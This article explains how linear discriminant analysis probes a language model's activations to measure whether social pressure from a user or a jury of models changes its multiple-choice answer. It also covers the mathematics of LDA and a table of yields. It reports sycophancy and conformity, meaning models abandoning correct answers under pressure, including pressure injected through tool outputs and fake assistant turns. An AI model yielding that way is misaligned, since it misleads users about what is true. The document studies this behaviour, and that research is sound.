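# Linear discriminant analysis as a probe of a language model's answer, and its limits as a measure of belief

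## What the probe reads and the experiment it serves

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) is a statistical method that separates labelled groups of data by finding a few directions along which the groups lie far apart compared with the scatter inside each group. In work on large language models, the data points are lists of numbers that the model computes while producing an answer, and the groups are the letters A to D of a multiple-choice test. Once LDA has located each letter's group, a researcher can ask the model the same question again with added text that argues for a wrong answer, and check which group the new point is closest to. *Not Just RLHF* (Kumarappan and Mujoo, 2026) uses this method for its main measure of social pressure on language models, and its appendix documents a set of prompts on which the measure failed.

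### A changed assessment or a changed statement

Language models often drop a correct answer when they are contradicted. Researchers usually call this sycophancy if a user contradicts the model, and conformity if a group of other models does. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) ask whether a model that gives in has "changed its mind, or only its statement". Social psychologists make the same distinction in people, between private acceptance and public compliance.

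The answer matters for systems that let several models debate and then take the view they converge on. If half the models that switch are only going along without being persuaded, the count overstates how much they agree. But a model that revises its answer because it treats testimony as evidence is doing something generally useful, and training it to hold firm may make it reject good corrections. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found signs of this trade-off in current commercial models. On questions where half the suggestions were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source instead, the rates were 27% and 98%.

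To test whether behaviour alone can settle which of the two is happening, Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. They reasoned that a model that was only accommodating the user should stop when the user could not see the answer. The user's false claim shifted answers by about the same amount in both cases. This is evidence against simple accommodation, but perhaps not strong evidence, because both versions also told models that they would be scored only on factual correctness, which may already have removed most of the reason to please anyone. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly establish what a model "thinks" beyond what it outputs.

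*Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) distinguishes conformity that uses others' answers as information from conformity driven by a pull to fit in. Both produce the same behaviour, so the study looks inside a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to compare the internal changes that go with each. Outsiders can only do this with models whose weights are public, which are mostly older and smaller than the ones people use every day. Conformity is not limited to small models, since every frontier model tested in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) conformed. A positive result from a probe does not settle whether anything inside a model should be called a belief.

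### Inside the model

Given a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which process the tokens in a series of steps called layers. Kumarappan and Mujoo mainly study Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and keeps a vector of 4,096 numbers for each input token (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024).

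A layer does not replace that vector. It computes something from it and adds the result back, so that the vector is a running total of everything the layers have contributed so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, which moves information from one token position to another, and the second from a small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. For the vector x at one position, entering layer ℓ:

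xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + (attention's addition) + (MLP's addition)

Since every component works on the same total, a researcher can stop at any depth and copy the vector out.

The model computes the next token from the vector at the final token of the prompt, called the last-token activation. Anything in the question, the options or the surrounding argument that affects the next token must therefore reach that vector by the final layer. Kumarappan and Mujoo examined this activation at 33 depths, the input to the first layer and the output of each of the 32 layers, which gives about 135,000 numbers per prompt.

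Nobody can interpret a model's activations by eye, so researchers use probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained on the activations without changing the model. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the idea for image-recognition networks and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the system. For four answer letters, a linear probe multiplies the activation by a table of 4 × 4,096 weights, adds four constants and converts the four scores into probabilities. If the probe picks the right letter on new examples, that layer contains information about the letter in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

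A probe of that size has 16,388 adjustable numbers, far more than the few hundred questions in a typical experiment, and Alain and Bengio warned that a probe with too many inputs can memorise its training set. Probing is also correlational, a standing criticism that Belinkov (2021) lists in *Probing Classifiers*. A probe can find information that plays no part in producing the model's output, and this problem is harder to fix than memorisation.

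### Making the next token a letter

The last-token activation helps in reading a model's answer only if the answer is the next token, which it often isn't. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways the first token can fail to show the answer. The model may begin with a sentence such as "I believe the answer is A", whose first token is "I". Or it may begin with "A" as an article, as in "A possible answer could be C", which a naive scorer will record as option A.

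Their remedy is to write the opening of the model's reply. The model continues from the inserted words as if they were its own, and after a phrase like "my answer is:" a letter is almost the only thing that fits. On MMLU, a standard multiple-choice benchmark, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 63.1% to 68.4%, while instructing the model to reply with a letter raised it only to 63.7%. Gemma-2-9B, a Google model of similar size, went from 33.9% to 72.1%. Neither model was trained further. Much of what looked like ignorance in Gemma came from checking for the answer in the wrong part of its reply.

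Kumarappan and Mujoo use the same technique. For their primary measurement, they end the prompt with "The correct answer is (" and take the activation there, one step before the letter. They also use prompts without this suffix, which stop where the model's reply begins. The most likely first tokens at that point include "The", "Based" and "I", and the letter may be a sentence or more away.

### The design of *Not Just RLHF*

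The title refers to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a late stage of training in which people's ratings shape how a model responds. Many researchers blame it for sycophancy, since people tend to rate agreement highly. Kumarappan and Mujoo wanted to test that explanation by comparing models before and after this stage, and to find where in the network the pressure takes effect. For both purposes, they needed questions that the model answers correctly without pressure.

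Kumarappan and Mujoo took 400 questions on US history, world history, philosophy and government from MMLU. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced this set of four-option questions, drawn from practice exams and similar material in 57 subjects. (Kumarappan and Mujoo call their pool "humanities", though Hendrycks and colleagues class politics as social science.) They kept a question only if Llama gave the correct letter a probability above 0.8 on the clean prompt, which is the question with nothing that argues for an answer. This makes a later error hard to attribute to ignorance, but it also limits the results to questions on which the model starts out confident. Ni and Zou note that models are more easily swayed on questions they are unsure of.

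For each question, Kumarappan and Mujoo then chose one of the three incorrect letters at random as the wrong target and used it in all conditions. The pressured prompt adds text to the question asserting that this target is the answer. Their running example asks what, according to Kant, is the only thing that can be called good without qualification. The options are (A) right action, (B) good consequences, (C) happiness and (D) a good will. On the clean prompt, the model correctly answers D. The wrong target is A, and the model answers A when the prompt includes responses from other models that all assert A.

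A random target is probably fairly easy for the model to resist. Shapira and colleagues instead used the wrong option that another model ranked as most plausible, and the Asch-style study found that conformity depends heavily on how close the suggested answer is to the model's own. Which random targets are drawn seems to matter little, though. When Kumarappan and Mujoo redrew all the targets twice and generated new arguments to match, the rate at which the model yielded to a jury of named models changed by less than four percentage points.

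Three other small models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) form the jury. They wrote their arguments beforehand, so there is no live debate. Their instructions presented the wrong target as correct and asked for two or three persuasive sentences supporting it. A second set of arguments is deliberately weak. Kumarappan and Mujoo used Claude Haiku 4.5 as a grader, and it judged that 16.6% of the supposedly persuasive explanations argued for the correct answer instead. Of the 400 questions, 136 had at least one such explanation. The named-jury prompt introduces each explanation by stating the wrong target as the answer, so these questions still apply pressure, though muddled pressure. The jury's measured effect grew when Kumarappan and Mujoo excluded these questions.

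The pressure comes in several forms. In the simplest, a single user insists on the wrong answer. In others, the prompt quotes three models, by name or as anonymous "perspectives", sometimes with a closing statement that all three agree. The position of the text also varies. Chat models receive their input as a series of turns, each tagged as coming from the user, the assistant (the model's own earlier replies) or an external tool. Kumarappan and Mujoo placed the jury's arguments in a user turn in some conditions, and in others in a tool's output or in assistant turns, where they look like the model's own earlier statements.

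Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used nearly the same set-up with the same Llama model: MMLU questions, a user who names a wrong letter, and prompts that end in "I believe the answer is (" with and without the user's opinion. But they kept only questions on which the model switched, which suits a search for the mechanism but cannot show how often switching happens. Kumarappan and Mujoo also kept the questions on which the model did not switch, so they can report a rate.

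### Reading the answer layer by layer

Kumarappan and Mujoo trained one four-way linear probe per layer on the clean last-token activations, then applied each frozen probe, without retraining, to the pressured ones. If pressure only blurred the answer, accuracy should fall towards chance, which is 25%. At the last layer it fell to 18.75% under the named jury, and to 1.5% when the jury's text was placed in assistant turns. On the Kant question, the last-layer probe predicted A with 81% confidence. Kumarappan and Mujoo conclude that pressure replaces one answer with another. This conclusion assumes that the directions the probe learned on clean prompts still mean the same thing on pressured ones.

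The logit lens needs no training. It takes the vector from an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final step, which normally turns the top-layer vector into token probabilities. In the Kant example, when the lens is restricted to the four letters, it shows A overtaking D at layer 17.

Chen and colleagues saw the answer emerge at the same depth in their prompts, with all four letters near 25% up to layer 16 and a sharp split afterwards. But when they copied activations from the plain run into the run with the user's opinion, the copying began to restore the original answer at around layer 12. So the opinion was already affecting the answer several layers before the lens showed any change. A flat reading from the lens means only that no letter is yet in a form the final step can decode.

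Kumarappan and Mujoo's headline figures are LDA yields, which come from neither tool. An LDA yield is the share of questions for which the layer 25 activation under pressure is closer to the average position of the wrong target's group than to that of the correct letter's group.

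## How linear discriminant analysis finds the answer classes

Kumarappan and Mujoo fit LDA to a calibration set of 400 clean activations at layer 25, one per question, grouped by correct letter. The fit reduces the activations from 4,096 dimensions to three and rescales those three by how much activations with the same letter normally vary. LDA measures closeness in this rescaled space rather than by ordinary distance in the original one, so a pressured activation can become closest to a different letter's group after a move that is tiny in the original space.

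The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced linear discriminant analysis in *The use of multiple measurements in taxonomic problems* (1936), using four measurements per flower from 50 flowers of each of three iris species. He looked for the weighted sum of the measurements that makes the difference between species means largest relative to the standard deviation within a species. According to Mardia (2023), in *Fisher's Pioneering work on Discriminant Analysis and its Impact on AI*, the original method separated only two groups, and Fisher included the third species by using a genetic hypothesis about where its mean should lie between the other two. Fisher began extending the method to more groups in *The Statistical Utilization of Multiple Measurements* (1938) and finished by 1940. C. R. Rao, one of his doctoral students, developed it for classification into several groups in 1948.

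### The ratio that LDA maximises

Take n activations in several classes, with nₖ of them in class k. Write mₖ for the mean of class k, which is its centroid, and m for the mean of all the activations. Two matrices describe the spread, each with 4,096 rows and columns:

W = (1/n) × the sum, over all activations x, of (x − mₖ)(x − mₖ)ᵀ, where k is the class of x

B = (1/n) × the sum, over all classes k, of nₖ(mₖ − m)(mₖ − m)ᵀ

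W, the within-class covariance, measures how the coordinates vary, separately and together, among activations that share an answer letter. Two questions with the answer C can differ in subject, length and wording, and W includes the variation these differences cause. B, the between-class covariance, depends only on where the centroids lie.

Projecting the activations onto a direction v turns each one into a single number, vᵀx. Within classes, these numbers have variance vᵀWv. The class means have variance vᵀBv. LDA looks for the direction with the largest ratio of the two:

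J(v) = vᵀBv / vᵀWv

Setting the derivative of J to zero gives Bv = J(v) Wv. If W has an inverse, v is therefore an eigenvector of W⁻¹B, which means that multiplying v by this matrix only scales it, by the ratio J(v). The eigenvector with the largest ratio is the first discriminant direction. Each later direction has the largest ratio among directions that are uncorrelated within the classes with all the earlier ones.

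For two classes there is a shortcut. B then depends only on the difference between the two means, δ, and the solution is

v ∝ W⁻¹δ

So LDA starts from the difference between the means and corrects it for how much the activations vary within a class.

Four classes allow at most three discriminant directions, however many coordinates the activations have. The deviations of the centroids from the overall mean, weighted by class size, add up to zero, so any three determine the fourth, and B has at most three independent directions. *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn, gives the geometric version that two points lie on a line and three lie on a plane. Four points likewise fit in a three-dimensional space. Kumarappan and Mujoo keep all three directions, so their reduction discards nothing that could help distinguish the centroids.

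### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations had only two coordinates and there were two classes, with centroids at (0, 0) and (2, 1). Within each class, the first coordinate has variance 4 and the second has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. W⁻¹δ then just divides each part of the difference by the variance on that axis:

v = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)

The centroids are twice as far apart on the first axis as on the second. LDA still gives the second axis eight times the weight, because the gap there is two standard deviations wide (1 divided by 0.5), while the gap on the first is only one (2 divided by 2).

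To compare directions, take the squared distance between the projected centroids and divide it by the projected within-class variance. Along the LDA direction this gives

(0.5 × 2 + 4 × 1)² / (0.5² × 4 + 4² × 0.25) = 25/5 = 5

and along the plain mean difference, (2, 1), it gives

(2 × 2 + 1 × 1)² / (2² × 4 + 1² × 0.25) = 25/16.25 ≈ 1.54

If both classes are Gaussian and equally common, a cut-off halfway between the centroids misclassifies about 13% of points when they are projected onto the LDA direction and about 27% when they are projected onto the mean difference.

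The gain comes with greater sensitivity to shifts along axes that vary little. A point that starts at the first centroid and moves along the second axis stays closer to that centroid by ordinary distance until it has moved 2.5 units, but LDA changes its assignment after 0.625. The effect is reversed on the first axis, where ordinary distance changes the assignment after 1.25 units and LDA after 5. LDA's sensitivity is correct for new points from the same population, since 0.625 is more than one standard deviation on the second axis and members of the first class seldom stray much further. But if a new feature of the prompt pushes every activation slightly along an axis that barely varied in the calibration set, LDA magnifies that push whether or not it has anything to do with the answer.

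### Whitening and Mahalanobis distance

The same calculation can be described as a change of units. Whitening, or sphering, multiplies every activation by W^(−1/2), the inverse square root of the within-class covariance. This removes the correlations within classes and makes the within-class variance equal to one in every direction. In the example, it divides the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5. The centroids then differ by (1, 2), and the squared length of that difference is 5, the separation LDA achieved.

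Ordinary distance after whitening is called Mahalanobis distance. In the original coordinates, its square is

D²(x, mₖ) = (x − mₖ)ᵀ W⁻¹ (x − mₖ)

It measures how far x is from a centroid in standard deviations, allowing for correlations between coordinates.

After whitening, the four centroids lie in a space of at most three dimensions. Any activation x has a part inside that space and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles adds the same amount to the squared distance from every centroid, so dropping it cannot change which centroid is nearest. The nearest centroid in the three-dimensional discriminant space is therefore also the nearest by Mahalanobis distance in all 4,096 dimensions, provided the software scales the three dimensions as whitening does.

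### When the nearest centroid is the best guess

Fisher's ratio makes sense for data of any shape. Calling the result the best possible classifier takes two further assumptions: that each class follows a Gaussian distribution, and that all classes share the same covariance W. scikit-learn derives the classifier from these assumptions with Bayes' rule. If πₖ is the share of examples that belong to class k, then

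log P(class k given x) = −½ D²(x, mₖ) + log πₖ + a constant

The most probable class is the one with the nearest centroid, after an adjustment in favour of common classes. If B were the correct letter twice as often as C, B's squared distance would be reduced by 2 log 2, or about 1.39, relative to C's. When the assumptions hold exactly, no other rule makes fewer errors on average. Kumarappan and Mujoo define yield by distance alone, which matches this rule if the letters are about equally common.

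If the classes have different covariances, the best boundaries are curved, and quadratic discriminant analysis can model them. It estimates a separate covariance matrix for each letter, each from only about a quarter of the examples.

Mardia checked whether the iris measurements fit the Gaussian assumption, using the skewness and kurtosis of each species, and found no significant departure. A single discriminant direction sorts all but 2 of the 150 flowers correctly, although it was found using those same flowers. The same check can't be run on 400 full activations from Llama, because Mardia's test statistics use the inverse of the covariance matrix, and the covariance matrix of those activations has no inverse.

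### More dimensions than examples

Fisher had four measurements of each of 150 flowers, while Kumarappan and Mujoo have 400 activations of 4,096 numbers each. Their covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which must be estimated from a calibration set of only about 1.6 million numbers.

The shortage makes W singular, so it has no inverse. Within each class, the deviations from the centroid add up to zero, so 400 activations in four classes give at most 396 independent deviations. In the other 3,700 dimensions, the estimated within-class variance is exactly zero. Activations surely vary along those dimensions too, but the sample is too small to measure how.

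The criterion J is unusable if these zeros are taken literally, because it becomes infinite along any direction where the centroids differ and the within-class variance is zero. Along such a direction, all the calibration activations with the letter A land on one point, all those with B land on another, and the separation looks perfect. With so many spare dimensions, such a direction will usually exist even if someone shuffles the labels at random. This is an extreme case of the memorisation that Alain and Bengio warned about.

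One remedy is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts W along the directions where it has some variance and sets the result to zero along the rest. This removes the infinities, but it also discards any difference between centroids in the other 3,700 dimensions, and it still divides by variances that may be very small. scikit-learn's default solver uses a related method. It works from a singular value decomposition of the data, which splits a table of numbers into independent directions, so it doesn't need to compute the covariance matrix.

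Another remedy is to add a constant λ to every diagonal entry of W, so that no direction has an estimated variance below λ. This is a ridge term. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, use it to define a whole family of directions for two classes:

v(λ) ∝ (W + λI)⁻¹δ

Here I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, W hardly matters and the direction is the plain mean difference. As λ shrinks towards zero, the direction approaches LDA, as long as W has an inverse. In the worked example, the family looks like this:

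| Ridge term λ | Weight on the second axis, relative to the first | Squared separation | Move along the second axis that changes the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LDA) | 8 | 5.00 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 1.75 | 1.96 |
| Very large (mean difference) | 0.5 | 1.54 | 2.50 |

A larger ridge term somewhat reduces the separation between classes on data like the calibration set, but it also makes the score less sensitive to changes along the direction in which the calibration activations vary little. The best setting depends on how much new activations will differ from the calibration activations, which can't be determined from the calibration set alone.

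Sadeghi and Becker point out that when W is singular, the direction approaches the part of the mean difference that lies outside all the observed within-class variation as λ approaches zero. The pseudo-inverse discards exactly this part. Two researchers could therefore both fit "LDA without regularisation" to the same activations, one with a pseudo-inverse and the other with a vanishing ridge term, and get perpendicular directions. Kumarappan and Mujoo define their measure as a three-component LDA on the clean activations, a definition compatible with any of these versions.

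The size of λ also means little by itself, because the scale of activations differs greatly between models. Sadeghi and Becker measured an average within-class variance per dimension of about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B. A ridge term of 1 would dominate the covariance in Llama and barely change it in Gemma. They therefore express λ as a multiple of this average.

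Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, named after the two statisticians who proposed it, avoids choosing λ by hand. It replaces W with

(1 − α)W + αtI

where t is the average variance per dimension and α is a number between 0 and 1 that a formula computes from the data. Dividing through by 1 − α shows that this gives the same direction as a ridge term of αt/(1 − α), so the method picks one member of the family automatically. The formula aims for an accurate estimate of the covariance. It takes no account of prompts that look unlike the calibration set, so it is probably a sensible default for clean questions and offers no particular guarantee for pressured ones.

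### Mean difference and logistic regression

Kumarappan and Mujoo cite *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) as their source for LDA. Marks and Tegmark studied whether Meta's LLaMA-2 models represent the truth of simple statements, such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". Their basic probe, which they call a mass-mean probe, subtracts the mean activation of the false statements from that of the true ones and scores a new statement by its projection onto the difference. A second version also uses the inverse covariance, so that the score depends on δᵀW⁻¹x, and they note that this version is the same as LDA.

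Marks and Tegmark also compare LDA with logistic regression, the usual way to train a linear probe. Logistic regression adjusts its weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible, without modeling how the activations spread. They prove that it finds the same direction as LDA when there are two Gaussian classes with a shared covariance and unlimited data.

Activation data rarely meet those conditions. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many different flat boundaries can usually separate the classes perfectly. Logistic regression with little or no penalty on its weights then tends towards the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. That boundary depends on a few activations near the edge of each class, while LDA uses every example to estimate the means and the covariance. So the frozen probe and the LDA in *Not Just RLHF* can classify the same pressured activation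 differently, even though both are linear and learned from clean prompts.

Logistic regression and LDA also share a property that is easy to overlook. The direction that best separates two classes is generally not the direction in which they differ. In the worked example the centroids differ by (2, 1), but LDA reads along (0.5, 4), because a reading along (2, 1) would pick up too much unrelated variation from the first axis. Marks and Tegmark prefer the plain mean difference partly for this reason, as a better guess at how the model itself represents truth. (Which direction works better for changing a model's behaviour is a separate question.)

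Marks and Tegmark apply the covariance correction only when the test statements come from the same dataset as the training statements. When they test on a different dataset, they use the plain mean difference, because the correction is only justified if the covariance of the new data is known. A pressured prompt seems much closer to the second case, since W comes from clean questions and the pressured activations may vary in other ways. Under their rule, the natural choice for scoring pressured activations would be the plain mean difference, though neither they nor Kumarappan and Mujoo draw this conclusion.

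This is a reason for caution more than evidence of an error. The rule was a design choice, and *The Geometry of Truth* mainly compares the plain mean difference with other kinds of probe. In the larger LLaMA-2 models, the plain mean difference worked on new datasets about as well as logistic regression did, so leaving out the correction made little difference there. The plain mean difference did worse in the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters.

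### LDA on activations in 2026

Recent work suggests that regularisation matters more than the choice between LDA and the mean difference. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026) built a filter for harmful prompts from the last-token activations of four model families, including Llama-3.1-8B. At each layer, they fitted an LDA with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage to separate harmful prompts from safe ones. A small classifier then flags prompts based on how their scores change from the first layer to the last. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged, on a scale up to 100.

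Using LDA instead of the mean difference improved F1 by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Leaving out shrinkage when training examples were scarce lowered F1 by up to 27 points. These results suggest that with few examples, the plain mean difference would do far better than LDA without shrinkage.

Mohammad and Bayazıt's results are also some evidence against the worry that LDA breaks down on unfamiliar data. They trained on prompts from one benchmark and tested on that benchmark and seven others. The filter beat earlier activation-based methods on average in all four model families. When they refitted the directions on five random splits of the data, the results were nearly parallel at every layer, with a cosine similarity above 0.97 (1 would mean identical directions). This agreement shows that the fit doesn't just reflect noise, but because random splits of one dataset all contain the same kinds of prompt,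 it is little evidence about what happens when every prompt gains a paragraph of argument.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, used LDA because the mean difference worked badly for them. They wanted a direction that separates reasoning that leads to a correct answer from reasoning that leads to an incorrect one, so that they could correct the incorrect reasoning while the model was still producing it. They scaled the correction by the projection onto this direction. With the mean difference, correct reasoning received a correction 39% as strong as incorrect reasoning did, which risked making right answers wrong. They attribute this to a small number of coordinates that vary enormously without carrying useful information. The first axis in the worked example has a mild form of this problem, which dividing by the variance directly corrects.

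The share of activation variance along the informative direction can apparently differ a great deal between models. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) collected conversations in which a user repeats a false claim or a strong opinion after the model has declined to agree. They labelled the model's next reply as sycophantic or not and fitted LDA to separate the two groups. The LDA direction accounted for 0.1% of the total variance in the activations in Gemma-3-12B and 84.7% in Llama-3.1-8B.

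In both models, logistic probes trained and tested on the same type of sycophancy separated the classes well, with an AUC of at least 0.91 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A direction can separate classes very well while holding almost none of the variance, because J is a ratio. In the worked example, with equally common classes, the LDA direction holds about 13% of the total variance, while the mean-difference direction holds about 82% but separates the classes less well. A search for the directions of greatest variance would have missed sycophancy in Gemma almost completely.

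Baez and colleagues conclude that Llama's activations in their data vary mainly by whether the reply is sycophantic. This may be right, but the LDA direction's share of the variation is surprisingly high. The largest direction left after removing that one held another 13.0%, so two directions account for nearly 98% of the variation in vectors of 4,096 numbers, across conversations on many subjects.

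Regularisation could be part of the explanation. There were at most 2,000 conversations, fewer than the number of dimensions in either model, so the fit depended on how the software handled a singular matrix. If it used the same fixed ridge term or numerical tolerance for both models, the difference in scale that Sadeghi and Becker measured between them would separate the results in this way. Because Llama's variances are tiny, its fitted direction would be close to the mean difference, which tends to account for a lot of variance, while Gemma's would stay close to the full LDA direction, which can account for very little. This is a conjecture from combining the two sets of numbers. Refitting LDA on both models with λ set relative to each model's average variance would test it.

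The classes in this study are also kinds of reply, and the activations come from the end of a finished reply. The 84.7% is therefore not evidence of how much variance separates the letters A to D in the same Llama model one step before it answers.

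## Scoring a pressured activation by its distance to the centroids

Kumarappan and Mujoo call the LDA they fit on clean activations CleanLDA. They fit it once for their main results and apply it unchanged to every kind of pressure, so differences between conditions come only from the pressured activations. The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the model on the 400 clean prompts, each ending in "The correct answer is (", and save the last-token activation at layer 25.
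2. Fit a three-component LDA to these activations, using the correct letters as labels.
3. Project the clean activations into the discriminant space and store the mean position of each letter, c_A to c_D.
4. Run the model on the pressured prompt for each question, save the activation at the same layer and position, and project it with the same LDA. Call the result z.
5. Compare the distance from z to the centroid of the wrong target w with its distance to the centroid of the correct letter y. The question counts as a yield if w is closer.
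6. Divide the number of yields by the number of questions, N.

As a formula:

LDA yield = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[ ‖zᵢ − c_w(i)‖ < ‖zᵢ − c_y(i)‖ ]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds for question i and 0 if it doesn't.

Steps 1 and 4 use the same 400 questions. LDA can partly memorise such a small calibration set, and a pressured activation still carries a lot of information about its question. Reusing the questions should therefore pull the activation towards the correct centroid and make yields somewhat too low. This prediction is based on how the fit works, and nobody seems to have measured the size of the effect. The classifier in *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing each example with centroids computed without that example.

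### Four letters in two dimensions

The real discriminant space has three dimensions, but two are enough to show how the scoring works. Suppose the centroids are at A (2, 0), B (−2, 0), C (0, 2) and D (0, −2). In the Kant question, the correct letter is D and the wrong target is A. The points equally far from A and D form the line x₁ + x₂ = 0, so an activation at (x₁, x₂) counts as a yield exactly when x₁ + x₂ > 0.

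| Position of z | Distance to D (correct) | Distance to A (target) | Signed margin | Yield? | Nearest of four | Softmax share of A against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −1.8) | 0.28 | 2.55 | −2.26 | No | D | 9% |
| (0.1, 0) | 2.00 | 1.90 | 0.10 | Yes | A | 53% |
| (1.5, −0.3) | 2.27 | 0.58 | 1.68 | Yes | A | 84% |
| (0, 2) | 4.00 | 2.83 | 1.17 | Yes | C | 76% |
| (−2, 0) | 2.83 | 4.00 | −1.17 | No | B | 24% |

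In the last two rows, an activation on C's centroid counts as yielding to A, and one on B's centroid counts as holding out, although neither is near the correct answer. This happens because yield leaves out the two letters that are neither correct nor the target.

The other columns show alternatives that keep more information. The signed margin is the distance to the correct centroid minus the distance to the target's, so it is positive for a yield, and its size shows how decisive the yield was. The nearest-of-four rule also includes the two ignored letters. A softmax converts distances into shares by dividing each centroid's exp(−distance) by the total. With only two centroids, the target's share is the logistic function of the signed margin and crosses 50% where the yield changes. At the point (0, 2), A's share is 5% with all four centroids, compared with 76% with two.

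If LDA's Gaussian assumptions hold and the letters are equally common, scikit-learn's documented formula implies a softmax over −½ times the squared distances. In the example, this makes the log-odds of A against D equal to 2(x₁ + x₂), which can grow without limit. The plain margin can't exceed 2.83, the distance between the two centroids. Choosing between these scores affects how confident the readout looks but not the yield.

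Kumarappan and Mujoo report one margin of this kind, for clean activations, using the nearest of the three wrong centroids in place of the target. They used it to investigate why philosophy questions had the highest average yield (80.7%) and government questions the lowest (66.6%). The mean margins in the four subjects all lay between −19.4 and −20.2 and did not correlate with yield (r = −0.074). They conclude that something other than a weak clean representation makes philosophy more open to manipulation. But with four subjects and almost no variation in the margin, the test had little chance of finding a relationship.

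A margin can't be larger than the distance between the two centroids, so some centroids must lie more than 19 units apart. If the software whitens the activations, a unit is about one within-class standard deviation. The letters may be that distinct one step before the model answers, but fitting an LDA to so few examples also pulls the calibration points in each class closer together. Clean activations from new questions would therefore probably have smaller margins.

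### What counts as chance

Yield compares only two letters, so its chance level is 50% instead of the four-way probe's 25%. This holds wherever the uninformative activations land. Suppose every pressured activation projected to the same point, a little closer to A than to D. A question with correct letter D and target A would count as a yield, and one with correct letter A and target D would not. The two cancel if they are equally common, which is roughly true when the targets are random. (Two of Kumarappan and Mujoo's charts of yield draw the chance line at 25%, which fits their probe but not this definition.)

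An undisturbed model should have a yield near zero. The yield was 0% when Kumarappan and Mujoo used a jury of four models that all argued for the correct answer, with their arguments placed in assistant turns.

A yield of 45% therefore has at least two explanations. Pressure may have cleanly switched 45% of the questions to the target, or it may have erased the answer on 90% of them, with half of those falling on the target's side by chance. The signed margins could distinguish the two cases, because the first would produce two separate clusters and the second would put most of the margins near zero.

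Lost information alone can't explain a yield rate well above 50%. Something must be pushing activations away from the correct centroid, though not necessarily towards the target. In the example, an activation that moves from D to C counts as a yield whichever wrong letter was the target.

### Yields under different kinds of pressure

The table gives Kumarappan and Mujoo's results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on suffixed prompts. "Strong" and "weak" describe the jury's arguments, and the consensus line is the closing statement that all three models or perspectives agree. The 95% intervals come from resampling the 400 questions 1,000 times.

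| Condition | LDA yield at layer 25, % | 95% interval | Frozen-probe accuracy at the last layer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool output, weak | 99.75 | 99.25–100 | 0.5 |
| Tool output, strong | 98.00 | 96.50–99.25 | 0.75 |
| Assistant turns, strong | 97.75 | 96.25–99.00 | 1.5 |
| Assistant turns, weak | 93.00 | 90.50–95.50 | 5.5 |
| Tool output, strong, no consensus line | 81.25 | 77.50–85.00 | 20.75 |
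| Anonymous jury, strong | 81.00 | 76.75–84.75 | 18.25 |
| Named jury, strong | 75.75 | 71.75–80.00 | 18.75 |
| Tool output, weak, no consensus line | 75.25 | 71.24–79.25 | 26.75 |
| Assistant turns, strong, no consensus line | 70.25 | 65.74–74.75 | 27.0 |
| Assistant turns, weak, no consensus line | 46.00 | 41.00–50.75 | 50.0 |
| User assertion, padded to the jury's length | 45.50 | 40.75–50.50 | 39.8 |
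| Anonymous jury, weak | 45.50 | 40.75–50.50 | 52.0 |
| Direct user assertion | 44.00 | 39.00–48.75 | 35.5 |
| Anonymous perspectives, strong, no consensus line | 35.75 | 31.24–40.25 | 63.0 |
| Named jury, weak | 30.25 | 25.75–35.00 | 53.0 |
| Anonymous perspectives, weak, no consensus line | 10.25 | 7.25–13.25 | 88.5 |

The yield ranged from 10.25% to 99.75% and rose with the size of the majority, which is good evidence that the readout responds to something real on suffixed prompts. With four jurors in a user turn, the yield was 12.75% when three argued for the wrong answer and 80.25% when all four did. In assistant turns, the yields were 60.25% and 97.5%.

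Adding the consensus line to the anonymous perspectives raised the yield from 35.75% to 81.00%, and naming the models did not raise it further. The named jury's yield of 75.75% is probably an underestimate, because some of the explanations argued for the correct answer. On the 264 questions where none did, the yield was 85.23%, which implies about 57% on the other 136.

Some of the effect may come from the wording of the prompt. Without jury text, the sentence "The correct answer is X" produced a yield of 64.00%, against 35.50% for a sentence asserting widespread agreement and 30.25% for one asserting that three models agree. Only the first repeats the suffix almost word for word, so the model could be completing a phrase it has just read. But the advantage nearly disappeared when the same sentences followed the anonymous perspectives (69.75% for the bare assertion and 67.75% for widespread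 agreement), so copying can't explain the whole effect.

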